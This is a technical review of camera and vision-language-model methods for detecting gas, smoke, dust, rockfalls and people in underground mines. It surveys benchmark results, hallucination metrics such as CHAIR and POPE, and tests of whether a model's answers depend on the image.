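Methane cameras commonly use detectors cooled to about −203 °C, according to Fierce Sensors' *Optical Gas Imaging Tools Reduce Product Loss For Oil & Gas Industry*. In a gassy mine, the equipment must also be unable to ignite the gas. According to an older NIOSH page, US rules require atmospheric monitoring systems in such mines to be intrinsically safe, meaning that they cannot release enough energy to cause an ignition. When the page was written, the approval criteria gave no specific guidance on diode lasers.

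Mining researchers have wanted a methane viewer for decades. *OFR-126-82 Visual Methane Indicator For Underground Coal Mines* (Bruno, 1979) describes tests of a hand-held infrared viewer in a laboratory and a working mine. The viewer gave readings, but its power supply and protective casing would have made it too heavy to carry, so Bruno recommended suspending the work. *A Second-Generation Remote Optical Methanometer* (Franks, Opferman and colleagues, 1997) describes a device, then in laboratory tests, for scanning faces more than 10 metres away while the operator stays under supported roof. A US research grant listed on Grantome was for building a handheld laser imager that could find stagnant pockets of methane. A laser imager supplies its own light, so it does not depend on a temperature difference between the gas and the wall.

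Developers can also connect a VLM to an infrared gas camera. *JVLGS* (2025) combines text with infrared video to outline industrial gas leaks, which blend into the background even in infrared. A model of this kind may find a faint plume that an operator overlooks, but it cannot find one that doesn't change the camera's signal.

### Smoke, steam and spray

Smoke, dust, steam and water spray are all small particles or droplets that scatter light. They lighten dark backgrounds and hide texture in much the same way, and the haze formula applies to all of them. The best clues for telling them apart are where the cloud starts, how it moves and how long it lasts, but a single frame shows little of this. Steam tends to fade within a few metres, while smoke from a fire can spread much farther along the roof.

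*SAFIRE* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tests how well VLMs understand fire and smoke. It has about 193,000 multiple-choice questions on 9,668 images from 20 kinds of scene, including house fires, explosions, metal forging and barbecues, but no underground mines. Ten open models averaged 61.9%, compared with about 25% for guessing. They scored 90.3% on whether people were present, 57.6% on where the fire or smoke was, and 42.9% on spatial relations.

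Part of the shortfall comes from errors in the test. Another VLM wrote most of the questions and answers, and people who checked 2,800 of them found 87.1% correct. But the researchers also told the models what kind of scene each image showed, which is help the models would not get from a mine camera.

The team also reports that models often mistake water vapour for smoke during firefighting and can mistake a warm-coloured light bulb for fire. Firefighters, hoses or a stage in the picture help to identify the cloud or glow. Underground, such context could be misleading. If a spray nozzle is always in view, a model that relies on context may misread real smoke beside it as mist.

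Early smoke is harder still because it is small. *SmokeBench* (Qi, Li and Barnes, 2025) tested VLMs on images from fixed wildfire cameras in Southern California, 5,046 with smoke and 1,000 without, and sorted the smoke images into five equal groups by plume area.

| Correct answers to "is there smoke?" | Smallest plumes | Middle group | Largest plumes | Smoke-free images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.9% | 77.0% | 93.1% | not reported |
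| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.1% | 71.3% | 88.2% | not reported |
| Idefics2 | 48.2% | 59.8% | 70.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.8% | 42.3% | 68.6% | 98.2% |

The false-alarm rates in the last column affect how to interpret the other results. Idefics2 seems to find small plumes far better than Qwen2.5-VL does, but it also reports smoke in half of the images that have none, so its performance on small plumes was little better than chance. GPT-4o's results look best, but without a false-alarm rate we can't tell how much of its lead comes from answering "yes" more readily. These are older models, and current ones may do better.

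Between the lowest-contrast group and the highest, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% for GPT-4o, from 58.8% to 78.6% for Gemini, and from 28.9% to 47.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers conclude that contrast matters much less than size. That holds for GPT-4o, but given the larger differences for the other two models, a mine should not assume that faint smoke is only slightly harder to detect.

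Most of the models could not locate the smoke. When asked for bounding boxes, the general VLMs scored a mean overlap (IoU) of zero. Grounding DINO, the prompted detector, reached 0.245, and a specialised YOLO smoke detector reached 0.773. Cutting each image into 12 tiles and asking about each tile separately worked better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 0.456 with this method, but zero when it had to name the right squares on a numbered grid.

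Asking about each of the 12 tiles also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the model's 1.8% false-alarm rate on whole images also applies to each tile, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per frame is 1 − 0.982¹², or about 20%.

A carbon monoxide sensor avoids much of this ambiguity, because steam and water spray do not produce the gas. But diesel exhaust and blasting also produce it, so a camera can still help an operator find out why a sensor has tripped.

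### Dust, and the limits of DustVeil

The most careful test of whether a camera can pick out dust underground comes from Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DustVeil*. They used six fixed colour cameras at one longwall, a long coal face where a cutting machine called a shearer travels back and forth beneath a row of powered roof supports. DustVeil is not a VLM. It combines three measurements, each between 0 and 1 for every pixel:

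- how much a normally dark background has turned grey, compared with a clean reference image from the same camera
- how much of the background's texture has disappeared
- how high the lowest of the red, green and blue values is in the area around the pixel, since haze raises all three.

The software combines the three values v, t and a as

score = 1 − (1 − v) × (1 − t) × (1 − a)

Several weak signs can together exceed the detection threshold of 0.375. For example, values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 combine to give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. Two further steps lower the score near bright lamps and on strongly coloured machinery.

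The researchers set the threshold on 144 images with artificial dust and fixed it before they opened the real test set. That set has 72 frames, 37 with dust and 35 without, from recording sessions not used in development. Two people outlined the dust by hand, using the second of video before and after each frame, and a third settled their disagreements.

The methods that Huang and colleagues compared included Grounded-SAM2, a text-prompted pipeline in which Grounding DINO draws boxes for "coal dust" and "airborne dust cloud" and a segmentation model called SAM 2 traces the outlines. The older dark-channel method uses only DustVeil's third measurement. EfficientAD learns what normal frames look like and flags departures from them.

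| Method | Overlap (IoU) with real dust | Image area flagged in dust-free frames | Image area flagged in spray-only frames | Share of the spray flagged as dust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DustVeil | 0.366 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 12.6% |
| Dark-channel method | 0.358 | 14.8% | 15.9% | 44.8% |
| EfficientAD | 0.294 | 13.9% | 14.5% | 34.7% |
| Grounded-SAM2 | 0.280 | 59.9% | 31.7% | 57.3% |

Grounded-SAM2 flagged more than a tenth of the image in every one of the 35 dust-free frames. An operator would soon ignore such a system. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the other methods had thresholds chosen on the artificial dust, while Grounded-SAM2 ran with one fixed prompt and a fixed box threshold of 0.20. In Essien and Frimpong's tests on miners, the best threshold for Grounding DINO was 0.34. A higher threshold would probably have reduced the falsely flagged area but missed more dust. The result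 is a reason for caution about using prompted detectors without tuning, but it doesn't show how well they can perform when tuned.

DustVeil's overlap of 0.366 is low. Dust has no sharp edge, so some disagreement is inevitable, but the two human annotators reached 0.79 with each other. DustVeil also did not clearly beat the dark-channel method at outlining dust (difference 0.008, 95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.038). Its advantage is that it flags much less of a clean image, but it still flagged more than 5% of the image in 26% of the dust-free frames.

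DustVeil did worst on small plumes. Where dust covered less than 3% of the image, it found 29% of the dusty area, with an overlap of 0.121. Where dust covered more than 20%, it found 78%, with an overlap of 0.596. These groups contain only six and eight frames. Overlap also ranged from 0.146 to 0.724 between cameras, so an average over a whole mine could hide a camera on which DustVeil hardly works.

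Suppressing lamps and coloured machinery cut the area falsely marked as dust in clean frames from 14.7% to 3.7%, but it also reduced the share of real dust found from 69.5% to 56.6%. Some of the dust lost this way was in front of the lamps. Operators who want to catch every plume would use less suppression than those who are already tired of alarms.

For live use, the team trained small neural networks to imitate DustVeil's output. One standard network reached an overlap of 0.432 with 2.2% false area, better than DustVeil on both measures. The team's own, smaller network had an overlap of 0.398 with 4.9% false area. It was the fastest, processing 233 frames a second across six video streams on a desktop graphics card.

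#### The water-spray test

Coal mines spray water to keep dust down, so a dust detector that responds to spray would raise false alarms whenever the sprays run. Huang and colleagues tested for this on 96 further frames from the same six cameras. Annotators watched two seconds of video on either side of each frame and noted whether the nozzles were running and whether the shearer was cutting. They classed 36 frames as dust only, 36 as spray only, 18 as mixed and 6 as uncertain.

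DustVeil marked 12.6% of the water spray as dust, while Grounded-SAM2 marked 57.3%. DustVeil flagged more than 5% of the image in 22.2% of the spray-only frames, compared with 97.2% for Grounded-SAM2. Grounded-SAM2 found only 48.6% of the real dust, so the words "coal dust" matched water at least as well as coal dust. It also flagged a smaller area in spray-only frames than in clean ones, which suggests that much of what it marked was unrelated to particles in the air.

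The main scores leave out the 18 mixed frames because the annotators could not reliably separate dust from spray in a single image. Shearers often run their sprays while cutting, so the main scores don't cover a common working condition.

#### No concentrations and no danger levels

DustVeil produces a score for each pixel, an outline of the plume and the share of the image the outline covers. Huang and colleagues state that none of these should be read as a dust concentration, a particle size, the source of the dust, or a verdict of safe, tolerable or dangerous. They had no dust-meter readings taken at the same time as the footage to compare with it.

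A given loss of contrast can come from thick dust over a short distance or thin dust over a long one. It also depends on particle size. A particle much larger than the wavelength of light blocks light roughly in proportion to its cross-section, which grows with the square of its diameter, while its mass grows with the cube. One gram of dust with a diameter of 2 micrometres therefore blocks about as much light as 10 grams with a diameter of 20. The two may look the same on camera, even though the finer dust can reach deep into the lungs and the coarser dust mostly cannot.

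General VLMs have no such restriction built in. If someone asks how dangerous the dust is, a model can answer "moderate", even though the image gives no basis for any danger level. A mine can prevent this by limiting the model to questions about where a plume is visible and whether it is growing, and by taking the danger level from a dust monitor.

### Fallen rock and moving rock

A camera with enough light can show that rock has fallen, a roadway is blocked or a support has buckled. This is useful after an accident, but it does not warn of a fall, because the movements beforehand are often only millimetres.

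Suppose a frame 1,280 pixels wide covers 10 metres of roadway. Each pixel covers about 8 millimetres, so a roof that sags by 3 millimetres moves less than half a pixel. If the software shrinks the frame to 448 pixels wide for a VLM, each pixel covers about 22 millimetres and a 14-pixel patch covers about 31 centimetres. The bracket that holds the camera may also move with the rock.

A camera can record cracks that widen over weeks, bulging mesh and bent props, and software could compare old and new frames. But the roof may be unstable even if the picture has not changed, because some failures, such as a sudden burst of highly stressed rock, can come with little or no visible sign.

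Surveyors can measure small movements with cameras by using photogrammetry, which calculates the three-dimensional positions of points from many overlapping photographs. *Automated Object Detection and Change Quantification in Underground Mines* (Tejada Peralta, Bakzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Janiszewski and colleagues that mapped tunnels to millimetre-scale accuracy with a 360-degree camera. A VLM that looks at one surveillance frame lacks the geometry and careful survey that produce this accuracy.

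Tejada Peralta and colleagues wanted to let rescuers see what has moved underground after an accident without sending anyone in. At a University of Kentucky underground test site, they took 40 pictures with a 360-degree camera and 121 scans with a LiDAR, an instrument that measures distances with laser pulses and works in darkness.

To compare two scans, the software first lines them up. It pairs each point in one scan with the nearest point in the other, shifts and rotates the scan to bring the pairs closer together, and repeats this until the fit stops improving. The researchers then drew a box by hand around a vehicle in each scan and measured how far the centre of the box had moved. The total displacement is √(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²), where Δx, Δy and Δz are the centre's shifts in the three directions.

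The researchers used LiDAR to detect that one vehicle had moved, but they did not measure movement of the roof or walls, and they give no error for the vehicle's displacement. A partly blocked view can easily cause an error. If only the nearest 4 metres of a 5-metre vehicle are visible in the second scan, the centre of its bounding box shifts by half a metre although the vehicle has not moved.

Measuring the roof this way would be harder. Small alignment errors built up between scans, and they matter much more for a movement of millimetres than for a displaced truck. The alignment step also assumes most of the scene has stayed still. If a long stretch of roof sinks together, the software may treat part of the movement as a difference in the scanner's position and remove it.

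Drawing boxes by hand is slow, so the team converted the scans into flat images and trained a YOLO model to find people and vehicles in them. On test images it found 15 of 21 vehicles, with no false vehicle detections. An automatic system would leave the six missed vehicles out of any comparison of positions. Neither the camera nor the LiDAR was certified for explosive atmospheres, which a mine may well have after an accident.

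### Describing a disaster in words

A rescue team might prefer a short description of what lies ahead to a set of bounding boxes. *Explaining the Unseen* (Jewel, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2025) presents MDSE, a system that writes such descriptions. It brightens the image, uses a segmentation model to pick out important regions, encodes the regions and the whole image separately, and passes both encodings to a language model that writes the caption.

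The abstract describes the accompanying dataset as the first collection of captioned images of "real underground disaster scenes", but according to the body of the paper, some of the images come from disaster films. The researchers gathered the rest through internet keyword searches and from existing datasets. The dataset has 300 images, each with five captions written by people.

MDSE uses images from films, which is understandable because real pictures of mine disasters are scarce. But film crews light scenes so that the audience can follow them, and place actors and debris where the camera can see them. Nobody lights or arranges a collapsed roadway for a robot's camera. Good results on MDSE are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would perform in a real rescue. Some of the dataset's published captions, such as "A yellow truck driving through a tunnel", also don't describe any hazard.

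MDSE scored 0.70 on CIDEr, a captioning measure, compared with 0.66 for the Qwen-2.5 baseline and 0.62 for BLIP-2. The paper's text names BLIP-2 as the next best model, but its results table puts Qwen ahead. MDSE's lead over Qwen is about 6%, roughly half the 12% improvement over "leading vision-language models" that the conclusion reports. The researchers fine-tuned the other models on the same data, which makes the comparison fairer, but the dataset has only 300 images, so a few captions could account for the 0.04 gap.

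CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. It compares single words and short phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. A simplified version with single words and equal weights is enough to show the problem:

score = shared words / √(words in the caption × words in the reference)

Take the reference caption "two miners trapped behind rocks in a dark tunnel", which has nine words.

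| Generated caption | Shared words | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "two people stuck behind fallen rocks" | 3 | 0.41 | None |
| "rocks in a dark tunnel" | 5 | 0.75 | Leaves out both miners |
| "two miners trapped behind rocks in a burning tunnel" | 8 | 0.89 | Invents a fire |

The only caption without an error gets the lowest score. The full CIDEr measure reduces this problem by comparing each caption with several references, but it still scores wording rather than missed people or invented fires. Its weighting can also make the problem worse. A word's weight is the logarithm of the total number of images divided by the number whose captions use it. In a set of 300 images, a word used for 150 gets a weight of log 2, or 0.7, and a word used for three gets log 100, or 4.6. If people often appear in the captions, leaving them out lowers the score only a little.

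Jewel and colleagues also report SPICE scores of 0.53 for MDSE and 0.51 for Qwen. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions instead of their wording. This is closer to what a rescuer needs, but SPICE penalizes a caption no more for omitting a miner than for omitting a truck. Measuring how often MDSE overlooks casualties or invents hazards would require listing the people and hazards in each image and checking every caption against that list.

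## Hallucination and grounding failure in hazard descriptions

Comparing a model's description with a list of what is in the frame reveals several kinds of error. These have different causes, so a change that reduces one kind may not reduce another.

### Four errors in one dark frame

Suppose a fixed camera covers a dark roadway. A loader is parked there with one headlamp on, and water spray drifts through the beam. A miner stands behind the loader, visible only from the chest up.

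| Model's output | What the frame shows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| "A second miner is lying beside the wall" | Bare rock beside the wall | Hallucination |
| "Smoke is rising from the loader" | Water spray | Misperception |
| "A loader is parked in the roadway" | A loader and a miner | Omission |
| "A miner is near the loader", because loaders usually have drivers | A miner, whom the model did not use | Grounding failure |

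Misperception is mislabeling something visible, while hallucination is describing something with no visible basis. The boundary is blurred, because a dark patch of rock may vaguely resemble a body, and many benchmarks count both errors as hallucinations. But the two need different remedies. A few seconds of video might help a model tell spray from smoke, but would not stop it from reporting a nonexistent second miner just because miners often work in pairs.

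Whether an omission counts as an error depends on the task. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) points out that captions are summaries, so nobody expects them to list every object. But if a system is meant to watch for people near machines, failing to report one is an error.

The grounding failure is the hardest to notice because the answer is correct, so an ordinary accuracy score counts it as a success. But the model would give the same answer after the miner had walked away. It might also miss a miner on foot in a roadway with no vehicle.

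Reassuring statements, such as "the air is free of gas", can be hallucinations too.

### Why models name things that are not there

One proposed cause of hallucination is that models learn which words and objects often appear together, and then mention an expected object even when it is not in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this on captioning models that predate today's VLMs. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the earlier words alone, then compared each captioning model's errors with those of both. The captioning models that hallucinated more made errors closer to those of the words-only model. Nearly all of them hallucinated a dining table more often than any other object, frequently after the word "sitting".

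The team also tested the models on pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. For one leading model, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. Such unfamiliar combinations are common in a mine after an accident.

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found the same tendency in early VLMs. In photographs containing a dining table, more than half of the objects the models invented were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in the image collection that supplied much of their training data. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the experiment on new combinations. Underground, miners usually wear a helmet, a cap lamp and a reflective vest, which are the items a safety check covers.

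Training can also increase hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioning models before and after further training to maximise CIDEr, the wording score also used for MDSE. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image rose in three models, in one case from 8.4% to 13.6%, stayed the same in the fourth and fell slightly in the fifth. CIDEr rewards expected phrases, so naming a likely but absent object does little to lower the score.

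VLMs often give a plausible answer about a blank image or an unrelated scan, a behaviour known as a mirage. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that ordinary training never scores the response to such an input, so the model answers as if it had filled in the missing image from the question. Training a model to distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones eliminated mirages on blank images. Some remained when the wrong image came from the same field as the right one, and the model started sometimes declining to answer about valid images. This is stronger evidence of a cause than the correlations above, because changing the training changed the behaviour.

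Prompt wording is a third possible cause. The question "Where is the smoke?" presupposes smoke, so a model may name a location even if there is none. Experiments support the broader claim that wording matters. When Li and colleagues asked the early model LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" of the same images, the share of outputs with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, partly because the descriptions were about 40% longer and had more room for errors. In a later test on building-site photographs, a stricter prompt cut GPT-4V's unsupported hazard claims from 55.0% to 34.2% of all its claims. That prompt added several instructions at once, including one to leave out any hazard without visible evidence. Neither experiment isolates the effect of presupposing a hazard, so that explanation is plausible but less well supported.

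### CHAIR and POPE

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the first widely used measure of invented objects, CHAIR. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects named / all objects named

CHAIRₛ = captions that name at least one absent object / all captions

Suppose a model writes four captions of mine frames and names ten objects in total. Two of the objects, a helmet and a fire extinguisher, are not in the frame, and both are mentioned in the same caption. CHAIRᵢ is 2/10, or 20%, and CHAIRₛ is 1/4, or 25%.

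CHAIR does not penalise omissions. A model that wrote only "a loader" for the frame described earlier would get a perfect score of zero despite leaving out the miner. The original version also recognises only 80 types of everyday object. The LLaVA result shows that a small change of wording can change the score substantially.

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid the wording problem. It tests models with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects in the image and half about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three lists: random objects, objects common in the whole collection, or objects that often accompany those in the picture. Questions from the last list are the hardest. A mine version would include a question about a helmet when the miner is bareheaded.

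Suppose a model answers 20 such questions, giving "yes" for nine of the ten objects that are present and four of the ten that are absent. Its recall is 90% (9/10), its precision is 69% (9/13), its accuracy is 75% (15/20), and its false-alarm rate is 40% (4/10).

The early VLMs did much worse. With random absent objects, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" 96% of the time. It found nearly every object that was present, but its accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. This bias is the opposite of the one in DarkQA and the fog tests, where models mostly answered "no". Mine operators therefore can't assume that errors on poor images will be the safer kind, or that every model will err in the same direction.

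Balanced questions also hide how many false alarms a model would raise when hazards are rare. If smoke appeared in 1 frame in 1,000, a model with 90% recall and a 40% false-alarm rate would raise about 400 false alarms for every frame that contained smoke.

Both measures are now mainly of historical interest. The photographs they use have been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. Researchers still report both measures. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, uses CHAIR on descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

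### Results for newer models

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares newer models across several types of question. Lower rates are better.

| Hallucination rate | Overall | Whether an object exists | Object attributes | Relations between objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 14.0% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
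| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 14.0% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.8% | 9.5% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

All four models did worse on questions about relations between objects than on questions about whether an object was present, and many mine hazards are relations, such as a person behind a reversing loader. The newer Qwen model also hallucinated more than the older one, so an update is a reason to test again. Hallucination rates were highest in a category labelled "Refuse", which presumably contains questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 hallucinated on 68.5% of these and Qwen3-VL-8B on 98.0%.

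Using several images adds another source of error. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) tested 29 models on questions about objects across more than one image. Average accuracy was 36.1%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64.4% and GPT-5 at 63.1%. Such errors could affect systems like MonitorVLM-v2, which passes three frames to its VLM at a time, although consecutive frames from one camera are probably easier to compare than unrelated pictures.

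OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may hallucinate less. None of these figures comes from a mine, and the scores also depend on the judge. In *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), three AI models judged the same VLM's answers about aerial and satellite images. Gemini 3 Pro put the hallucination rate at 56.9%, Qwen3-Max at 58.0%, and GPT-5.2, which was stricter about faulty reasoning, at 64.2%. A difference of a few points between two products therefore means little unless the same judge scored both.

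### Hazard tests on building sites

Most hazard-specific evidence comes from construction. In *Prompt to Protection*, Chaudhary, Uddin and colleagues (2025) gave five general VLMs 16 photographs in which a panel of 17 experts had found 120 hazards. The first prompt asked for all potential hazards. The second added a list of ten energy sources that can injure people, such as gravity, electricity and sound, with examples of each. The third also included three worked examples, which left 13 photographs for testing.

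| Precision / recall | Simple prompt | With energy list | With list and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 42% / 29% | 47% / 62% | 55% / 80% |
| GPT-4.5 | 32% / 38% | 60% / 70% | 59% / 86% |
| o3 | 29% / 33% | 57% / 72% | 56% / 76% |
| GPT-4o | 25% / 30% | 33% / 68% | 50% / 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 31% / 33% | 40% / 62% | 56% / 73% |

Better prompts roughly doubled recall or more, but some of that gain may come from the hazard list in the prompt rather than the picture. The same group's *How Reliable Are Large Language Models?*, which uses the same photographs and largely the same simple-prompt results, shows that the models most often missed hazards such as noise, weather and radiation. A photograph does not show noise, but a model whose prompt includes "equipment noise" can name it whenever a drill is in view, much as another model infers a miner from a loader. This inference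 is reasonable for noise, but it raises recall without showing that the model inspects the scene more carefully.

Even with worked examples, 40% to 50% of the hazards the models named were not on the experts' list. Some of these may have been real hazards that the experts left out, rather than hallucinations. Every photograph contained at least five hazards, so the study did not test what the models would report for a safe scene.

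Fine-tuning helped more with precision. In *Tailored Vision-Language Solutions for Comprehensive Hazard Identification on Construction Sites*, Chen and Yin trained Qwen2-VL-7B on photographs of 31 kinds of hazard. Precision rose from 36% to 86% and recall from 28% to 65%. (The abstract gives the starting precision as 0.495, but that is the size of the gain.) The model still missed about a third of the hazards, even though the researchers had removed blurred and low-quality pictures. For comparison, they used CLIP to match each picture to the 31 hazard labels. Its recall was 100% but its precision was 5.5%, because it assigned nearly every label to every picture. As in the other study, each photograph contained at least one hazard.

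VLMs are even less reliable on video. *iSafetyBench* (Abdullah, Rawat and Vyas, 2025) contains 1,100 YouTube clips of factories, warehouses, building sites and shops, each 4 to 8 seconds long. Eight VLMs, none adapted to the task, had to choose the right description from 16 options. On the 420 hazard clips, the best model, Ovis2-8B, scored 40.3% and GPT-4o scored 37.3%, compared with about 6% for guessing. In one clip, Ovis2-8B classified a person escaping from danger as someone operating a rolling machine unsafely.

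The wrong options were deliberately similar to the right one, so many of these errors are probably misperceptions. Because every question had a correct answer among the options, the benchmark does not measure how often a model would report danger in an ordinary clip.

Some studies do not measure hallucination. *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (2025) scored hazard answers mainly by their similarity to reference texts. Ten models scored between 0.77 and 0.88 on one such measure, BERTScore. "The worker is wearing a harness" and "the worker is not wearing a harness" are very similar texts, so a high score is weak evidence that the hazard a model describes is real.

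### Retrieving similar scenes

Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models*, measured hallucination directly and tried to reduce it. Their system works in three steps:

1. CLIP converts the new photograph into a vector, and a search finds the five most similar pictures among 1,040 labelled ones.
2. GPT-4V receives the photograph, the labels of the five similar scenes and a list of visible warning signs. It may confirm a hazard only if it finds at least one sign from each of three groups: human behaviour, physical conditions, and organisational failures such as a missing barrier.
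3. For each confirmed hazard, the system searches for relevant regulations, and a language model writes the report.

The test set had 260 photographs with 421 labelled hazards. Annotators checked every false claim against the full-resolution photograph and called it a hallucination if none of the required signs was visible. If a sign was visible but the situation was safe, or the picture was too poor to tell, they recorded the error separately. The hallucination rate is the share of all hazard claims that were hallucinations.

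| GPT-4V with | Precision | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 45.1% | 65.8% | 55.0% |
| Structured prompt | 61.2% | 70.3% | 34.2% |
| Majority vote of five answers | 67.4% | 72.4% | 27.8% |
| A second check of each claim | 75.8% | 70.6% | 18.5% |
| List of warning signs | 90.2% | 86.1% | 8.1% |
| Similar scenes | 95.0% | 89.8% | 4.3% |
| Similar scenes and warning signs | 98.7% | 89.9% | 1.0% |
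| Full system, including the report | 93.9% | 89.6% | 6.1% |

In the last two rows, the hallucination rate rises from 1.0% after GPT-4V confirmed the hazards to 6.1% in the finished reports. In a few cases, the language model added unsupported hazards after it received the regulations. A mine that uses such a system could send the operator the list of confirmed hazards instead of the finished report.

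The full system also reduced hallucination with four other VLMs, from 44.9% to 4.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 62.3% to 11.2% with LLaVA-1.6.

Retrieval works only if the library contains something relevant. The hallucination rate was 3.8% when at least one of the five retrieved pictures showed the same hazard as the new picture, and 26.3% when none did. Retrieving 20 pictures instead of five found a relevant one more often, but the hallucination rate rose to 8.0%. The labels of the retrieved pictures can lead the model to make false claims about the new one. With five pictures, Orooje and colleagues traced a third of the remaining false claims to these labels.

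The results are probably optimistic for a new site because the test photographs came from the same three collections as the library, although the team kept scenes separate and removed five near-duplicates. With the general prompt, 54.9% of claims were false and 55.0% were hallucinations, which is the same figure apart from rounding. The annotators must have classed essentially every false claim as a hallucination, so their rule for distinguishing the two made no difference there. The study also does not report how many hazard-free photographs led to a claim.

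### What changes underground

Asking a model "What hazards are present?" assumes that there is a hazard. That is reasonable for inspection photographs, which people usually take because something looks wrong. But a fixed camera in a mine records mostly normal work, so the same question can cause a false alarm on nearly every frame.

Darkness also makes hazards harder to confirm. The full system found 93.5% of hazards in Orooje and colleagues' clearest photographs, compared with 84.6% in dark ones, 80.6% in those where something blocked part of the hazard, and 77.2% in blurred ones. The hallucination rate rose from 3.0% in the clearest photographs to between 5.2% and 6.8% in the other groups. "Dark" meant roughly the darkest 15% of a set of building-site photographs, most of which would look bright next to an image from a coal face.

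Poor images may also disrupt the search for similar scenes. CLIP vectors become more alike as image quality falls, so a dark frame of a rockfall might retrieve other dark frames instead of other rockfalls. The hazards that matter most underground also have the fewest examples. The library's 1,674 labelled hazards included 170 collapses but only 16 fires or explosions, and the test set had five collapses and one fire or explosion.

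The requirement for three groups of warning signs would need to change. A fire in an empty roadway or a roof fall with nobody nearby involves no visible human behaviour, so a model that followed the rule strictly would never report either. Requiring several signs makes sense for a hazard such as working at height, but a single clear sign should be enough for fire or collapse.

Fixed cameras let a mine build a library of images from the same view, including harmless scenes that resemble hazards, such as spray in a headlamp beam. Matching a new image to one of these could help prevent the model from falsely reporting smoke. The system took 3.6 seconds per image on average, so it would suit checks on selected frames better than continuous video.

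### Testing whether an answer depends on the image

Researchers can test grounding by changing the image or the question and checking whether the answer changes as it should. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes the simplest comparison as

r_img = M(x, q) and r_∅ = M(∅, q)

where M is the model, x the image, q the question and ∅ the absence of an image. If the model describes visual evidence in both cases, its answer to the real image may not depend on that image either.

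For the miner behind the loader, a fuller set of tests would be:

| Test | What a grounded model should do |
|---|---|
| Ask for the region that shows the miner | Mark the visible head and chest |
| Replace the miner with the background | Stop reporting a miner |
| Cover an equal area of bare wall | Keep reporting a miner |
| Swap in a frame with the same loader and no miner | Stop reporting a miner |
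| Send a blank image | Say that it can't tell |
| Ask "Is the roadway empty?" instead of "Is anyone there?" | Change "yes" to "no" |

Suppose a test has 200 frames with one miner each, and the model reports a miner in 180 of them, for a recall of 90%. The testers then replace each miner with background from the same camera, and the model still reports a miner in 60 of those 180 frames. Only 120 answers, or 60% of the 200 frames, changed when the miner was removed. If covering bare wall also changes 20 of the 180 answers, the editing itself, rather than the missing miner, may have caused some of those 120 changes.

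A model can be right to give the same answer after a miner is edited out of a frame. For example, light from the miner's cap lamp may still be visible on the opposite wall, which is evidence that someone is there. Testers should therefore inspect a sample of the edited frames. Matched pairs of real frames avoid most editing problems and are easy to get from a fixed camera.

The blank-image test is the easiest of these to run and to pass. A supplier could train a model to stop hallucinating hazards on blank images without fixing the hallucinations it produces when given a mine image that doesn't match the current scene. Mismatched images are much closer to what the model receives when a camera freezes or the software mixes up two video streams.

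Running the whole test set without images is also useful. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* cites earlier work in which at least one leading model answered three quarters of a benchmark's questions correctly without the images. Questions that a model can answer this way reveal little about its vision, so a mine should remove them or report their results separately.

Asking a model to mark the region where it sees a hazard does not always show whether its answer is grounded in the image. In SmokeBench, general VLMs often detected smoke but could not place a box around it, so a wrong box does not prove that the answer was a guess. Models can also outline hazards that are absent, as Grounded-SAM2 did when it marked large areas of dust-free frames as dust.

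### MineLISA

Some models produce an image region as part of their answer. LISA is a VLM that takes an instruction, such as "Please find people in this image", and returns a mask marking the matching pixels. When the instruction calls for a mask, LISA's language model outputs a special token. The software passes that token's internal vector to a segmentation network, which produces the mask.

In *From Foundation to Field*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) adapted LISA to mines and called the result MineLISA. They trained it on 2,247 images and validated it on 571 from MUSeg, a collection of images from six underground mines in China. They kept the image encoders and most of the language model fixed and trained small additional matrices in the language model's attention layers. To help with thin objects such as cables and pipes, they gave extra weight to a loss that measures overlap.

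MineLISA reached a gIoU of 0.446 and a cIoU of 0.531. gIoU averages the overlap across samples, while cIoU divides the total shared area by the total combined area, so large objects count for more. Suppose the predicted and true masks for a nearby miner together cover 10,000 pixels and share 9,000, while in another sample the model completely misses a distant miner of 100 pixels. The gIoU is (0.9 + 0)/2, or 0.45, but the cIoU is 9,000/10,100, or 0.89. gIoU is therefore more informative for finding people.

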